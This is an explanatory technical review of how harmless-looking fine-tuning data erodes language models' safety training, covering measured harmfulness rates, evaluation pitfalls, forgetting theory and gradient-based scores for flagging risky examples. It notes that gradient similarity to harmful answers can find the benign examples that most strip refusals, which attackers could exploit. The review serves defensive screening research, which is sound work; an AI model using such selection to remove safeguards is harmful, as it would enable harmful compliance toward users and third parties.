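# Predicting which fine-tuning data erodes a language model's safety: task similarity and gradient interference

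## What is safety erosion, and what should a predictor of it do?

Safety erosion is a rise, after fine-tuning, in how often a language model complies with harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, usually to adapt it to one job, such as summarizing contracts or solving school mathematics. Even datasets with no harmful content can cause erosion, though some cause a lot and others almost none. Since 2023, researchers have tried to identify which datasets erode safety, preferably before fine-tuning a model on them.

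### Safety training and fine-tuning

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and picking from the likely ones. It learns to do this in its first and longest stage of training, on a very large body of text, which gives it no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards through safety training. They show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, such as "I can't help with that," or they collect ratings of its answers and train it toward the better-rated ones. Some evaluators now also count other kinds of answer as safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that explain the harm in a request and offer general information, but nothing someone could use to cause damage.

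Safety training by example and ordinary fine-tuning run on the same machinery. A model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers written together as θ. For a training example with prompt u and desired answer a, the loss is

ℓ(θ) = −log p(a | u; θ),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. It is near zero when the model was almost certain to answer that way, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. The gradient, ∇ℓ(θ), is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the weights. A training step moves the weights a short way against it:

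θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ),

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice each step averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. The rule has no term for anything the model learned earlier. If a step that improves a model's arithmetic also makes a refusal less likely, ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to correct for it.

Many people fine-tune a model without changing all its weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 LoRA addition to it has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% as many. Companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models through a programming interface. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered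 AI (HAI), customers can update such a model with their own data without direct access to its parameters.

### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used two models that are now outdated, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model from OpenAI, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca, about 50,000 general instructions with answers from an earlier OpenAI model, and on Dolly, 14,624 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. They first removed examples with safety-related wording, so that nothing in the data would reinforce refusal. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. Each run lasted one epoch, and the Llama-2 runs used the officially recommended settings.

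To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the model fully complied with the request. The harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
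| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning made the model less safe in every combination. Training on 100 openly harmful examples had a much larger effect, raising the rate of harmful responses to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2. The Alpaca runs still produced between a fifth and a third of that increase, even though nobody intended harm.

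Training settings also affect how much safety a model loses. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and cut the batch size from 128 to 16, Llama-2's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on the same Alpaca data was 46.4% instead of 16.1%. With LoRA at its recommended settings, the rate was 25.2%. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% in Llama models, without losing performance on the task, by carefully choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. They conclude that poor training choices, more than any unavoidable trade-off, often explain the damage.

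Results on newer models are less uniform. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on five harmless datasets. Llama-3.2-1B's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.4% to 17.1% after training on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A predictor that assumes fine-tuning always reduces safety would have been wrong about the Qwen3-4B result.

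### Safety as the first of two tasks

Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. One is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on instruction data rewards answering, so the model may become more likely to answer any request, including harmful ones. The other is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new. The field of continual learning studies how a model can learn a sequence of tasks without this loss.

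Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, made the second explanation into a formal framework. Safety training is task 1 and the user's data is task 2. Let θ_safe be the weights after task 1 and θ* the weights after task 2. The aim is to learn the user's task while keeping the loss on the safety examples about where it was:

L_safe(θ*) ≈ L_safe(θ_safe).

Plain fine-tuning minimizes only the loss on the user's data, so L_safe can rise. Treating erosion as a rise in L_safe gives researchers a quantity to measure and lets them apply findings from continual learning about which new tasks make a model forget an earlier one.

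Alssum and colleagues ran the safety training themselves, on 10,000 examples, and then fine-tuned the resulting Llama-2 model with LoRA on three harmless tasks. The share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely came to 66.0% after GSM8K, 46.4% after a set of programming problems and 6.2% after SST2, which asks for the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. A tenfold spread between datasets, with the model and the learning rate held fixed, is the kind of difference a predictor would have to foresee. (A commercial model with heavier safety training might well show smaller numbers.)

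Methods from continual learning protected the model, which is some evidence that the erosion is forgetting. One method keeps a small store of safety examples and rehearses them during fine-tuning, and it cut the GSM8K figure to 0.5%. This is weak evidence about the cause, because rehearsing refusals would bring them back whatever had removed them. Stronger evidence comes from a second method, which stores no safety examples and only penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on the user's own data. It still cut the figure to 2.7%, so drift away from the original model seems to matter in itself.

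In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the human-written or model-generated answers with answers from Llama-3.2-1B, then fine-tuned that same model on the result. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers. Fine-tuning alone is therefore not enough to explain the damage, and the answers must also contain something new to the model in content or format. This is consistent with forgetting, though it does not rule out the tension with helpfulness.

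### What a predictor could forecast

A company that sells fine-tuning might receive a customer's file of 20,000 harmless-looking examples. It may want to know which of them threaten the model's safety, so that it can inspect or drop them. To do this, it needs a score for every example. Qi and colleagues had warned that attackers might search harmless data for the most damaging examples, and He, Xia and Henderson (2024) showed in *What is in Your Safe Data?* that gradients can be used to find them.

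The company may instead care only whether the file as a whole will do more damage than another customer's file. Averaging the scores of individual examples may not answer this, because examples can reinforce or cancel one another during training. The hardest task is to predict after how many steps, or at what learning rate, a particular run will make the model stop refusing. This requires the training settings and some idea of how far the weights can move before they leave the safety basin, the region around a safety-trained model within which it stays safe. A ranking of datasets may still hold after a change in learning rate that makes all of them worse, but a forecast of the failure rate will not, as the jump from 16.1% to 46.4% on identical data shows.

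Predictors also differ in what they need to produce a score. An advance predictor is a score computed from the starting model and the data, without first running the fine-tune it is meant to predict. It can still require a lot of compute, because taking a gradient for every example uses roughly as much as an epoch of training. Many of these scores also need an anchor set, a small reference set of harmful or safe answers to compare the candidates with.

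Other scores compare the model before and after fine-tuning, for example by measuring how far its weights moved or how its activations on harmful requests changed. Once the fine-tuned model exists, anyone can send it a few hundred harmful requests and count how many it answers, so these scores have little use as forecasts for that model, but they can help trace the damage to particular examples or test an explanation of it. A trial fine-tune on a sample of the data comes before the full run, but it still requires a finished fine-tune, so it does not count as an advance predictor.

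### How to test a predictor

The basic test of a predictor is whether the examples it scores highest erode safety more than random examples do. *DataShield* (2026), which proposes one of the newer scores, reports that models often lose their safety even after fine-tuning on random benign examples. A high failure rate after training on the 1,000 top-scored examples is therefore weak evidence for a predictor unless training on 1,000 random examples from the same dataset, with the same settings, gives a clearly lower rate.

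The lowest-scored examples need testing too. If they also erode safety, the score is measuring something other than danger, perhaps only how unusual an example is. One version of the gradient score from He and colleagues failed in this way. A finer test is to split the ranking into several slices and check whether the damage falls from each slice to the next. All these tests use groups of examples because the effect of one example among thousands is too small to detect. A good result therefore shows that the score is right on average, but not how often it is wrong about individual examples.

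For whole datasets, researchers can use Spearman's rank correlation to compare the predicted order of damage with the actual order. A value of +1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a plausible score that fails. For nine sets of harmless training data, the researchers recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the prompts before any fine-tuning, and then how often the fine-tuned model answered harmful requests. The correlation was +0.10. Two of the sets had similar scores, 0.91 and 0.94, but the models trained on them answered 69% and 5% of harmful requests, respectively. Nine sets with one run each make a small sample, but a useful predictor would separate two sets whose results differ that much.

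If the predictor answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a dataset will push the failure rate above some limit, a suitable measure of its performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen damaging dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Even when the AUC is high, the user must still choose a cutoff, and a cutoff that works for one model may not work for another.

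Another test of a predictor is whether the examples it selects also damage other models. Its scores usually come from one model's gradients or activations, so examples that damage only that model may reflect a quirk of its training. If the same examples also damage a larger model, or one from another company, the score more likely reflects a property of the data.

Chance limits what any of these tests can show. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score after four epochs was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, partly because the model's answers were sampled randomly. Explaining a gap of that size between two datasets is therefore not evidence that a predictor works unless the study repeats each run several times.

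### Why attack success rates from different studies do not compare

The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The name comes from research on attacks, though a study of erosion often just sends the plain request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives the formula as

ASR = N_violating / N_evaluated,

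the number of responses that break the rules divided by the number evaluated, and advises reading it beside the rate of unsafe responses without an attack. For fine-tuning, the matching baseline is the rate before training.

Computing an attack success rate (ASR) requires deciding which responses count as violating. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that automated judges encode different definitions of success. The method that takes the least compute searches for refusal phrases and counts every response without one as a success. Other methods use a language model to grade how harmful or useful the response is. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured one attack on three models both ways and got an ASR of 96.0% from phrase matching and 2.7% from a grading model. When they read 50 responses selected from one of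 the models, they found that 31 only repeated the request in English, without refusing or helping.

The founding study has the same problem. Qi and colleagues tested their Alpaca models again on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, using a phrase-matching judge. With both the requests and the judge changed, the same GPT-3.5 Turbo model scored 20.2%, compared with 31.8% on their own test, and the same Llama-2 model scored 5.2%, compared with 16.1%. Even the direction of an effect can depend on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that training on GSM8K made Llama-3.1-8B safer when tested on one set of harmful requests and less safe when tested on another.

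The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the number of tries. Some studies count a request as answered if the model complies in any of K responses. If it complies on each try independently with probability p, the chance that it complies at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a model that complies 1% of the time reaches about 60% over 90 tries.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Comparing the 66.0% from Alssum and colleagues with the 16.1% from Qi and colleagues fails the first condition, because the models, requests, judges and training all differ. Comparing datasets within one study is much safer, but the second condition can still fail. After training on multiple-choice questions,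 Qwen3-4B appeared to go from 27.0% harmful answers to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that one such model was producing mostly single letters, many of which the judge had marked as unsafe.

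## Does forgetting depend on how similar the old and new tasks are?

If safety erosion is a kind of forgetting, research on forgetting may help identify which fine-tuning data is dangerous. Continual learning researchers have closely studied whether forgetting depends on the similarity between the old task and the new one. Intuitively, similar tasks should interfere less. A network that can already tell cats from horses should need only small changes to tell dogs from deer, and small changes should cause little forgetting.

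Similar tasks tend to use the same parts of a network, so a new task that resembles the old one may require only small changes, but those changes fall on weights that the old task depends on. A very different task may require large changes and still have little effect on the old task, because it mostly changes weights that the old task hardly uses. These two effects oppose each other, and several studies have found that forgetting is worst when the new task is moderately similar to the old one.

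### Forgetting in image classifiers

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) got opposite answers from two experiments. Both used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. In the first experiment, a network learned to tell two classes apart, such as deer and dogs, and then learned a second pair. It forgot less when the second pair was also animals (cats and horses) than when it was vehicles (planes and cars). In the second experiment, the network first learned deer, dogs, ships and trucks together, and then cats and horses. It generally forgot more about deer and dogs, which are similar to the new classes, than about ships and trucks.

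Ramasesh and colleagues attribute the difference to the features each network had learned. Training only on deer and dogs doesn't require a network to represent vehicles differently from animals, so even planes and cars activate much the same features as animals do. A network trained on deer and trucks together has learned to separate animals from vehicles, so later training on cats barely affects how it classifies trucks. The similarity of two tasks therefore depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the pictures.

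To vary similarity smoothly, the researchers blended old and new training data. With x₁ and y₁ as an old picture and its label, and x₂ and y₂ as a new pair, each blended example was

x = λx₂ + (1 − λ)x₁,  y = λy₂ + (1 − λ)y₁.

At λ = 0 the second task repeats the first, and at λ = 1 it is entirely new. The first task included a third class, "other," made of random pictures from the remaining classes, so that the network would learn to represent unfamiliar pictures differently. Forgetting was worst at intermediate values of λ. Blended photographs are an artificial test. Also, λ changes the pictures and the labels together, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

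A more natural test used CIFAR-100, a similar collection with finer classes. After the network learned six broad categories, the researchers changed the species in two of them, for example replacing foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons. Performance on the four unchanged categories fell most for large carnivores and less for devices, food containers and vehicles.

Most of the damage was in the layers nearest the output. In one type of network, accuracy on the first task fell from 77% to 59% after training on the second. A linear classifier trained on the retrained network's internal activations reached 76%. The network still held nearly all the information needed for the first task, but its last layers no longer used that information correctly.

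### The smallest case

The peak also appears in linear models, where Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) calculated forgetting exactly in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* Their result is easiest to follow with two tasks of one example each.

The model predicts w · x, the dot product of its weights w and an input x. The two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are vectors of length 1 at an angle θ to each other. The correct answers are y₁ = w* · x₁ and y₂ = w* · x₂, so a model with weights w* does both tasks perfectly. Training starts at w = 0 and continues on each task until the squared error is zero.

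With a single example, the gradient always points along the input, so training on task 1 moves the weights only along x₁. It stops at

w₁ = (w* · x₁) x₁.

The second input can be split into a part along x₁ and a part at a right angle to it: x₂ = cos θ x₁ + sin θ u, where u has length 1. Training on task 1 taught the model nothing about the direction u. Let a = w* · u, the part of the solution that task 1 leaves unlearned and task 2 needs. Before training on task 2, the model's error on it is

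y₂ − w₁ · x₂ = a sin θ.

Training on task 2 then moves the weights along x₂ until this error is gone:

w₂ = w₁ + (a sin θ) x₂.

The prediction for the first example was exactly right, and this step changes it by (a sin θ)(x₂ · x₁) = a sin θ cos θ. The squared error on task 1, which is the forgetting, is now

F = a² sin²θ cos²θ.

| Angle between inputs | Correction that task 2 requires (a sin θ) | Share of it that reaches task 1 (cos θ) | Forgetting |
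|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.17a | 0.98 | 0.029a² |
| 45° | 0.71a | 0.71 | 0.25a² |
| 90° | a | 0 | 0 |

At 0° the model already gives the correct answer to task 2, so there is no error to correct. At 90° the correction is as large as it can be, but it moves the weights in a direction that doesn't change the model's output on the first input. Forgetting is worst at 45°, where the correction is fairly large and much of it also affects that output. Forgetting therefore increases with the angle up to 45° and decreases above it.

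When each task has many examples, a set of angles replaces the single θ. Evron and colleagues proved that the model is guaranteed to forget nothing, whatever the correct answers are, if and only if every angle is 0° or 90°. The angle that causes the most forgetting depends on the training schedule. It is 45° after a single pass through the two tasks, but their formula puts it at about 13° after ten rounds of alternating between them, when forgetting at that angle is less than 0.02a². Ordinary fine-tuning never returns to the safety data, so the single pass is the closer comparison.

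Forgetting can be much worse over a long sequence of tasks, even when each task is similar to the one before. Evron and colleagues constructed such sequences, after which the model had forgotten almost everything. Comparing each new task only with the previous one would have missed this. The same could be true of a language model that goes through a series of mild fine-tunes.

### Similar inputs and similar answers

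The derivation assumed that one solution fits both tasks. Without that assumption, let δ be the model's error on the second example before training on it. The same steps give F = δ² cos²θ. If the two inputs are identical but their correct answers differ, cos θ is 1 and the whole correction damages the first task. Forgetting therefore peaks when the inputs are most similar, rather than at intermediate similarity.

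Two tasks can be similar in their inputs, in their answers or in both. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) used artificial tasks to study these two kinds of similarity separately. Each task has its own teacher, a small network with fixed weights that produces the correct answers. Another network, the student, learns to reproduce those answers. Because the researchers choose the teachers' weights, they can set the similarity between two tasks exactly.

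Feature similarity is how closely the teachers' weights from the input to the hidden neurons match. These weights determine what each hidden neuron detects. Readout similarity is how closely their weights from the hidden neurons to the output match. These determine how each hidden neuron affects the output. For example, classifying digits as odd or even and classifying them as small or large could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could share a readout.

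In the simplest version, each teacher had one hidden neuron and the student had two, enough for both tasks. The student forgot most when the teachers' features were moderately similar. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can easily use one neuron for each of two unrelated teachers, but that moderately similar teachers are harder to separate.

In larger networks, the result also depended on when forgetting was measured. Peak forgetting during training was lowest when the tasks had unrelated features and identical readouts, but forgetting at the end of training was lowest when they had identical features and readouts. Very similar tasks could cause a large error at first, which further training repaired. Which fine-tuning datasets cause the most forgetting could therefore depend on whether training stops after one epoch or continues until the loss stops falling.

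Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived a formula for a linear version of this problem. Let ρₐ be the correlation between the two tasks' input features and ρ_b the correlation between their readouts, both from 0 to 1. After training on task 2, the performance that remains on task 1 is

R = 1 − ρₐ²(ρₐ² − 2ρₐρ_b + 1).

An R of 1 means no forgetting, 0 means the model is no better at task 1 than before it learned anything, and a negative value means it is worse. If the readouts are identical (ρ_b = 1), forgetting again peaks in the middle, at ρₐ = 0.5, but R is still 0.94 there. If the features are identical and the readouts unrelated (ρₐ = 1, ρ_b = 0), R is −1. Familiar inputs with new answers therefore cause far more forgetting than anything on the curve with the well-known peak, while new inputs cause almost none, whatever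 the answers.

Experiments with a small nonlinear network on modified images of handwritten digits showed the same pattern. Shuffling the pixels between tasks left performance on the first task high, but pairing the same underlying variables with different answers pushed it below chance.

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, measure similarity as the distance between the two tasks' true solutions, w₁* and w₂*. All their inputs are random and come from the same distribution, so only the correct answers differ between tasks. For two tasks with n examples each and a model with p parameters, where p is larger than n, the part of the expected forgetting that depends on similarity is

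(n/p) ‖w₂* − w₁*‖².

Forgetting grows steadily, without a peak, as the solutions to the two tasks move apart. In a test on handwritten digits, a network first learned to recognize whether a digit was in the set 0 to 4, then learned to do the same for a second set. The more digits the two sets had in common, the less the network forgot. When they had none in common, the second task required the opposite answer for every picture.

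With four tasks, the relationship can reverse. When Lin and colleagues made the first two tasks more similar to each other while keeping both unrelated to the last two, average forgetting increased. This is partly because they measure forgetting as the performance lost since the model finished learning each task. A model trained on task 2 after a very different task 1 learns task 2 less well, so its performance on task 2 has less room to fall later. Their formula gives this reversal only when the number of examples per task exceeds about 38% of the number of model parameters, a ratio far higher than is typical for large language models.

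### The effect of model size

Even when the answers stay the same, the peak appears in only some models. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) studied a linear model whose second task is a randomly rotated copy of the first. The rotation affects a share α of the dimensions, from α = 0 (the same task) to α = 1 (as different as possible). They also varied the model's overparameterization, which is how many more parameters it had than it needed to fit the data.

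For a highly overparameterized model, the worst-case expected forgetting is α²(1 − α)², as a fraction of an untrained model's error. It is zero at α = 0 and α = 1 and peaks at 0.0625 when α = 0.5. This curve has the same form as the one Hiratani found for identical readouts. For a model with just enough parameters to fit the data, forgetting is 2α, which rises linearly to twice the untrained model's error at α = 1.

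The difference arises because the typical angle between random directions depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a plane are 45° apart on average, which is the worst angle in the two-example case. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they are almost always close to 90° apart, where forgetting is near zero. A completely different task is therefore harmless only if the model has many more dimensions than each task's data occupies. In the formula for models between these extremes, moderately similar tasks cause more forgetting than completely different ones only when each task's data occupies less than about 5% of the model's dimensions.

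The researchers checked this on handwritten digits by shuffling a square of pixels in the middle of each 28 × 28 image. In a network with hidden layers of 400 neurons, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, and less severe when they shuffled the whole image. In a network with only 20 neurons per layer, shuffling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as shuffling part of it.

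A language model with billions of parameters and a few thousand fine-tuning examples looks highly overparameterized by a simple count, which would suggest that forgetting peaks at intermediate task similarity. This prediction is uncertain because Goldfarb and colleagues leave transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work, and because it is not clear how to count the dimensions that a set of refusals occupies.

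### Newer results

A recent theoretical paper, *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), finds no peak. It gives upper bounds on forgetting in online continual learning, and making a later task less similar to the first never lowers these bounds. This does not prove that forgetting itself never falls, but in the accompanying experiment, forgetting rose with the number of classes in the last task that were absent from the first. Because the experiment changed similarity by replacing classes, its result is closer to that of Lin and colleagues than to results from experiments that rotate or shuffle the inputs.

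There is also some evidence from language models. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the components that matter most for each task in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B. The more of these components two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one task damaged performance on the other. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning improved performance on the other task in every combination tested, by between 2% and 84%. Freezing any large set of components protects old skills to some extent, so this result should be compared with freezing the same number at random. Overlap alone does not cause damage, since a task shares all its components with itself and fine-tuning on a set of Yelp reviews made the models better at that same task.

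In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers, Graham (2023) found that task similarity had no statistically significant independent effect on forgetting. The study, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, is a University College London master's thesis that went online in August 2026. A program learned to cross a small network of paths in as few steps as possible, trained on an altered version, and then tried the original again. Across 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity, the change in the number of steps it took on the original ranged from almost zero to about 7,000, with no consistent relationship to how much the network had changed.

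This is weak evidence that similarity does not matter. The alterations covered only the first quarter of the possible range, and very similar and very different networks were rare in the sample. Graham also measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so a program that got better at the original task counted as having forgotten it. The program stored what it learned in a table with a separate entry for each move, so it lacked the shared features that produce the peak in neural networks.

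### What carries over to safety

The linear theory assumes that a single model can solve both the old and new tasks. This assumption fits harmless fine-tuning well, since a model clearly can both solve school mathematics and refuse harmful requests. The two-example case shows that learning the second task can still damage performance on the first, even though nothing in the new data contradicts the old. If the fine-tuning data instead contains helpful answers to requests that the model had learned to refuse, it pairs familiar inputs with new answers, and the theory predicts severe damage.

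For data between these cases, the prediction depends on which similarity is measured. Topics are easy to compare, but experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that topic similarity can mislead, because forgetting depends on how the particular model represents the examples. Researchers can still use representation similarity to predict forgetting, since the model's activations are available before fine-tuning, and they have tested it directly on safety data. Gradients provide more information because they reflect both how much a new example requires the model to change and how much of that change affects the old task.

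Safety training also differs from the tasks in these studies. Lee and colleagues gave their student a separate set of output weights for each task, while a language model uses the same output weights for refusals and mathematical solutions. Their tasks, like the image tasks, had one correct answer for every input. Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests and answer others across an unlimited range of subjects, and which ones it should refuse is partly a matter of judgment. These studies also mostly measured a gradual rise in error, but a small change in the probability of a refusal's first few words can turn the refusal into a full answer or have no visible effect.

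Alssum and colleagues found that fine-tuning on school mathematics made their model far less safe than fine-tuning on film reviews, although both subjects are far from harmful requests. The form of the answers may matter more than the subject here, since a worked solution looks more like a full answer to a harmful request than a one-word verdict on a film does. The theory is consistent with either subject or form mattering more, because it does not specify which features of a text the model treats as similar. A general rule about similarity is therefore little help in predicting such results.

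## How do gradients show that learning one thing will damage another?

Comparing gradients avoids having to decide which features of two texts count as similar. Two examples are close by this measure if training on one moves the weights in a direction that also affects the loss on the other, even if a reader would see no resemblance. The calculation is short and needs only the current weights and the two examples.

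### One training step

Let z be a fine-tuning example and z′ a second example, such as a refusal. If the weights change only a little, from θ to θ′, the loss on z′ changes by about its slope times the movement:

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · (θ′ − θ).

A training step on z moves the weights by θ′ − θ = −η∇ℓ(z; θ). Substituting this into the first line gives

ℓ(z′; θ′) − ℓ(z′; θ) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ).

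The loss on z′ therefore changes by about −η times the dot product of the two gradients. The approximation leaves out terms of order η², so halving the learning rate halves the predicted change but cuts the error to about a quarter.

In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) used "transfer" for a positive dot product, where learning z also lowers the loss on z′, and "interference" for a negative one, where learning z raises that loss. The dot product is the same in either order, so if a step on an arithmetic problem makes a refusal less likely, a step on that refusal from the same weights would damage the arithmetic equally.

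Which sign is dangerous for safety depends on z′. Interference is dangerous when z′ is a refusal, while transfer is dangerous when z′ is a harmful answer, because the step makes that answer more likely.

### What normalizing discards

Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient on a harmful answer is (3, 4), and the learning rate is 0.01. Three harmless examples are candidates for fine-tuning.

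| Candidate's gradient | Dot product with (3, 4) | Predicted drop in harmful loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 2.4 | 0.024 | 0.96 |

If the harmful example's gradient is (3, 4) and a fine-tuning example's gradient is (4, 3), their dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. A gradient descent step on the fine-tuning example with a learning rate of 0.01 then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.24. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the harmful answer's probability, this drop multiplies that probability by e^0.24, or about 1.27. A fine-tuning gradient of (−4, 3) is at a right angle to the harmful one, so a small step along it barely changes the harmful loss.

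The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths, here 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Replacing (4, 3) with (0.4, 0.3), which points in the same direction but is a tenth as long, leaves the cosine unchanged, so normalizing discards a tenfold difference in predicted effect. This is an improvement if the length reflects something irrelevant to safety, but a mistake if the gradient is short because the model already gives the example's answer with near certainty, since training on that example will then change little.

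Cosines between real gradients are much smaller, as expected with billions of weights. He et al. compared gradients from harmless data with those from harmful examples and found cosines of 0.05 for answers in list form, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random selections.

### From forgetting to data attribution

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) made the dot product into a test for every training step in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Their method stores some examples from each earlier task. Before each step, it computes the new gradient g and the average gradient gₖ on the stored examples of task k, and requires

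g · gₖ ≥ 0 for every earlier task k.

If a step fails the test, the method replaces g with the nearest gradient that passes. The method raised final average accuracy from 43% for an ordinary network to 89% on a sequence of 20 tasks with rotated handwritten digits, with five passes through each task's data. The test assumes that steps are small and that the stored examples represent the old tasks well.

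Riemer and colleagues tried to shape the gradients themselves. Their ideal training objective for two examples is

L(z) + L(z′) − α ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′),

where α sets how strongly to reward gradients that agree. A model trained this way should suffer less interference from data it has not yet seen. Optimizing the last term exactly would require second derivatives, so they used a cheaper approximation.

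Neither method gives a formula for the forgetting that remains at the end of a new task. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) derived one in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*. They treated the network as a linear model whose input features are the gradients of its output, an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is most accurate for very wide networks whose weights move little. For one new task, their result gives the bound

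forgetting ≤ σ² cos²ψ ‖r‖².

Here σ measures how strongly the old task's data varies along its main direction in feature space, and ψ is the smallest angle between the two tasks' feature spaces. The vector r is the model's remaining error on the new task, rescaled according to the new data's features. In the earlier case of two examples at an angle θ, σ = 1, ψ = θ and r = a sin θ, so the bound equals the exact forgetting, a² sin²θ cos²θ.

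In an experiment with 15 rotated-digit tasks, accuracy on the first task fell more when its feature space overlapped more with that of the last task. The theory assumes that gradient features stay fixed, but they kept changing as the network learned the tasks.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied the same dot product to a different problem, data attribution, which traces a model's behavior to particular training examples. Their method, TracIn, appeared in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It adds up the predicted drops in the loss on z′ over every step t that used the training example z:

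TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θₜ).

Keeping the weights from every training step is impractical, so in practice the sum covers only a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. This takes much less work but can make the estimates less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

In a small digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978, which is good evidence for the first-order rule over a single step. TracIn also ranked more than 80% of deliberately mislabeled photographs among the 20% of training examples with the greatest influence on their own loss. This is weaker evidence that the method can compare different examples, because the dot product of a gradient with itself is just its squared length.

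### Choosing data for language models

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapts TracIn to language models to choose fine-tuning data that builds a particular skill. It uses a few demonstrations of the skill as the examples z′ and keeps the candidates whose gradients best match theirs. Llama-2-7B scored 50.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on the top 5% of about 270,000 examples, compared with 46.5% after training on a random 5%. He and colleagues used the same kind of score to rank data by danger, with harmful answers in place of the demonstrations.

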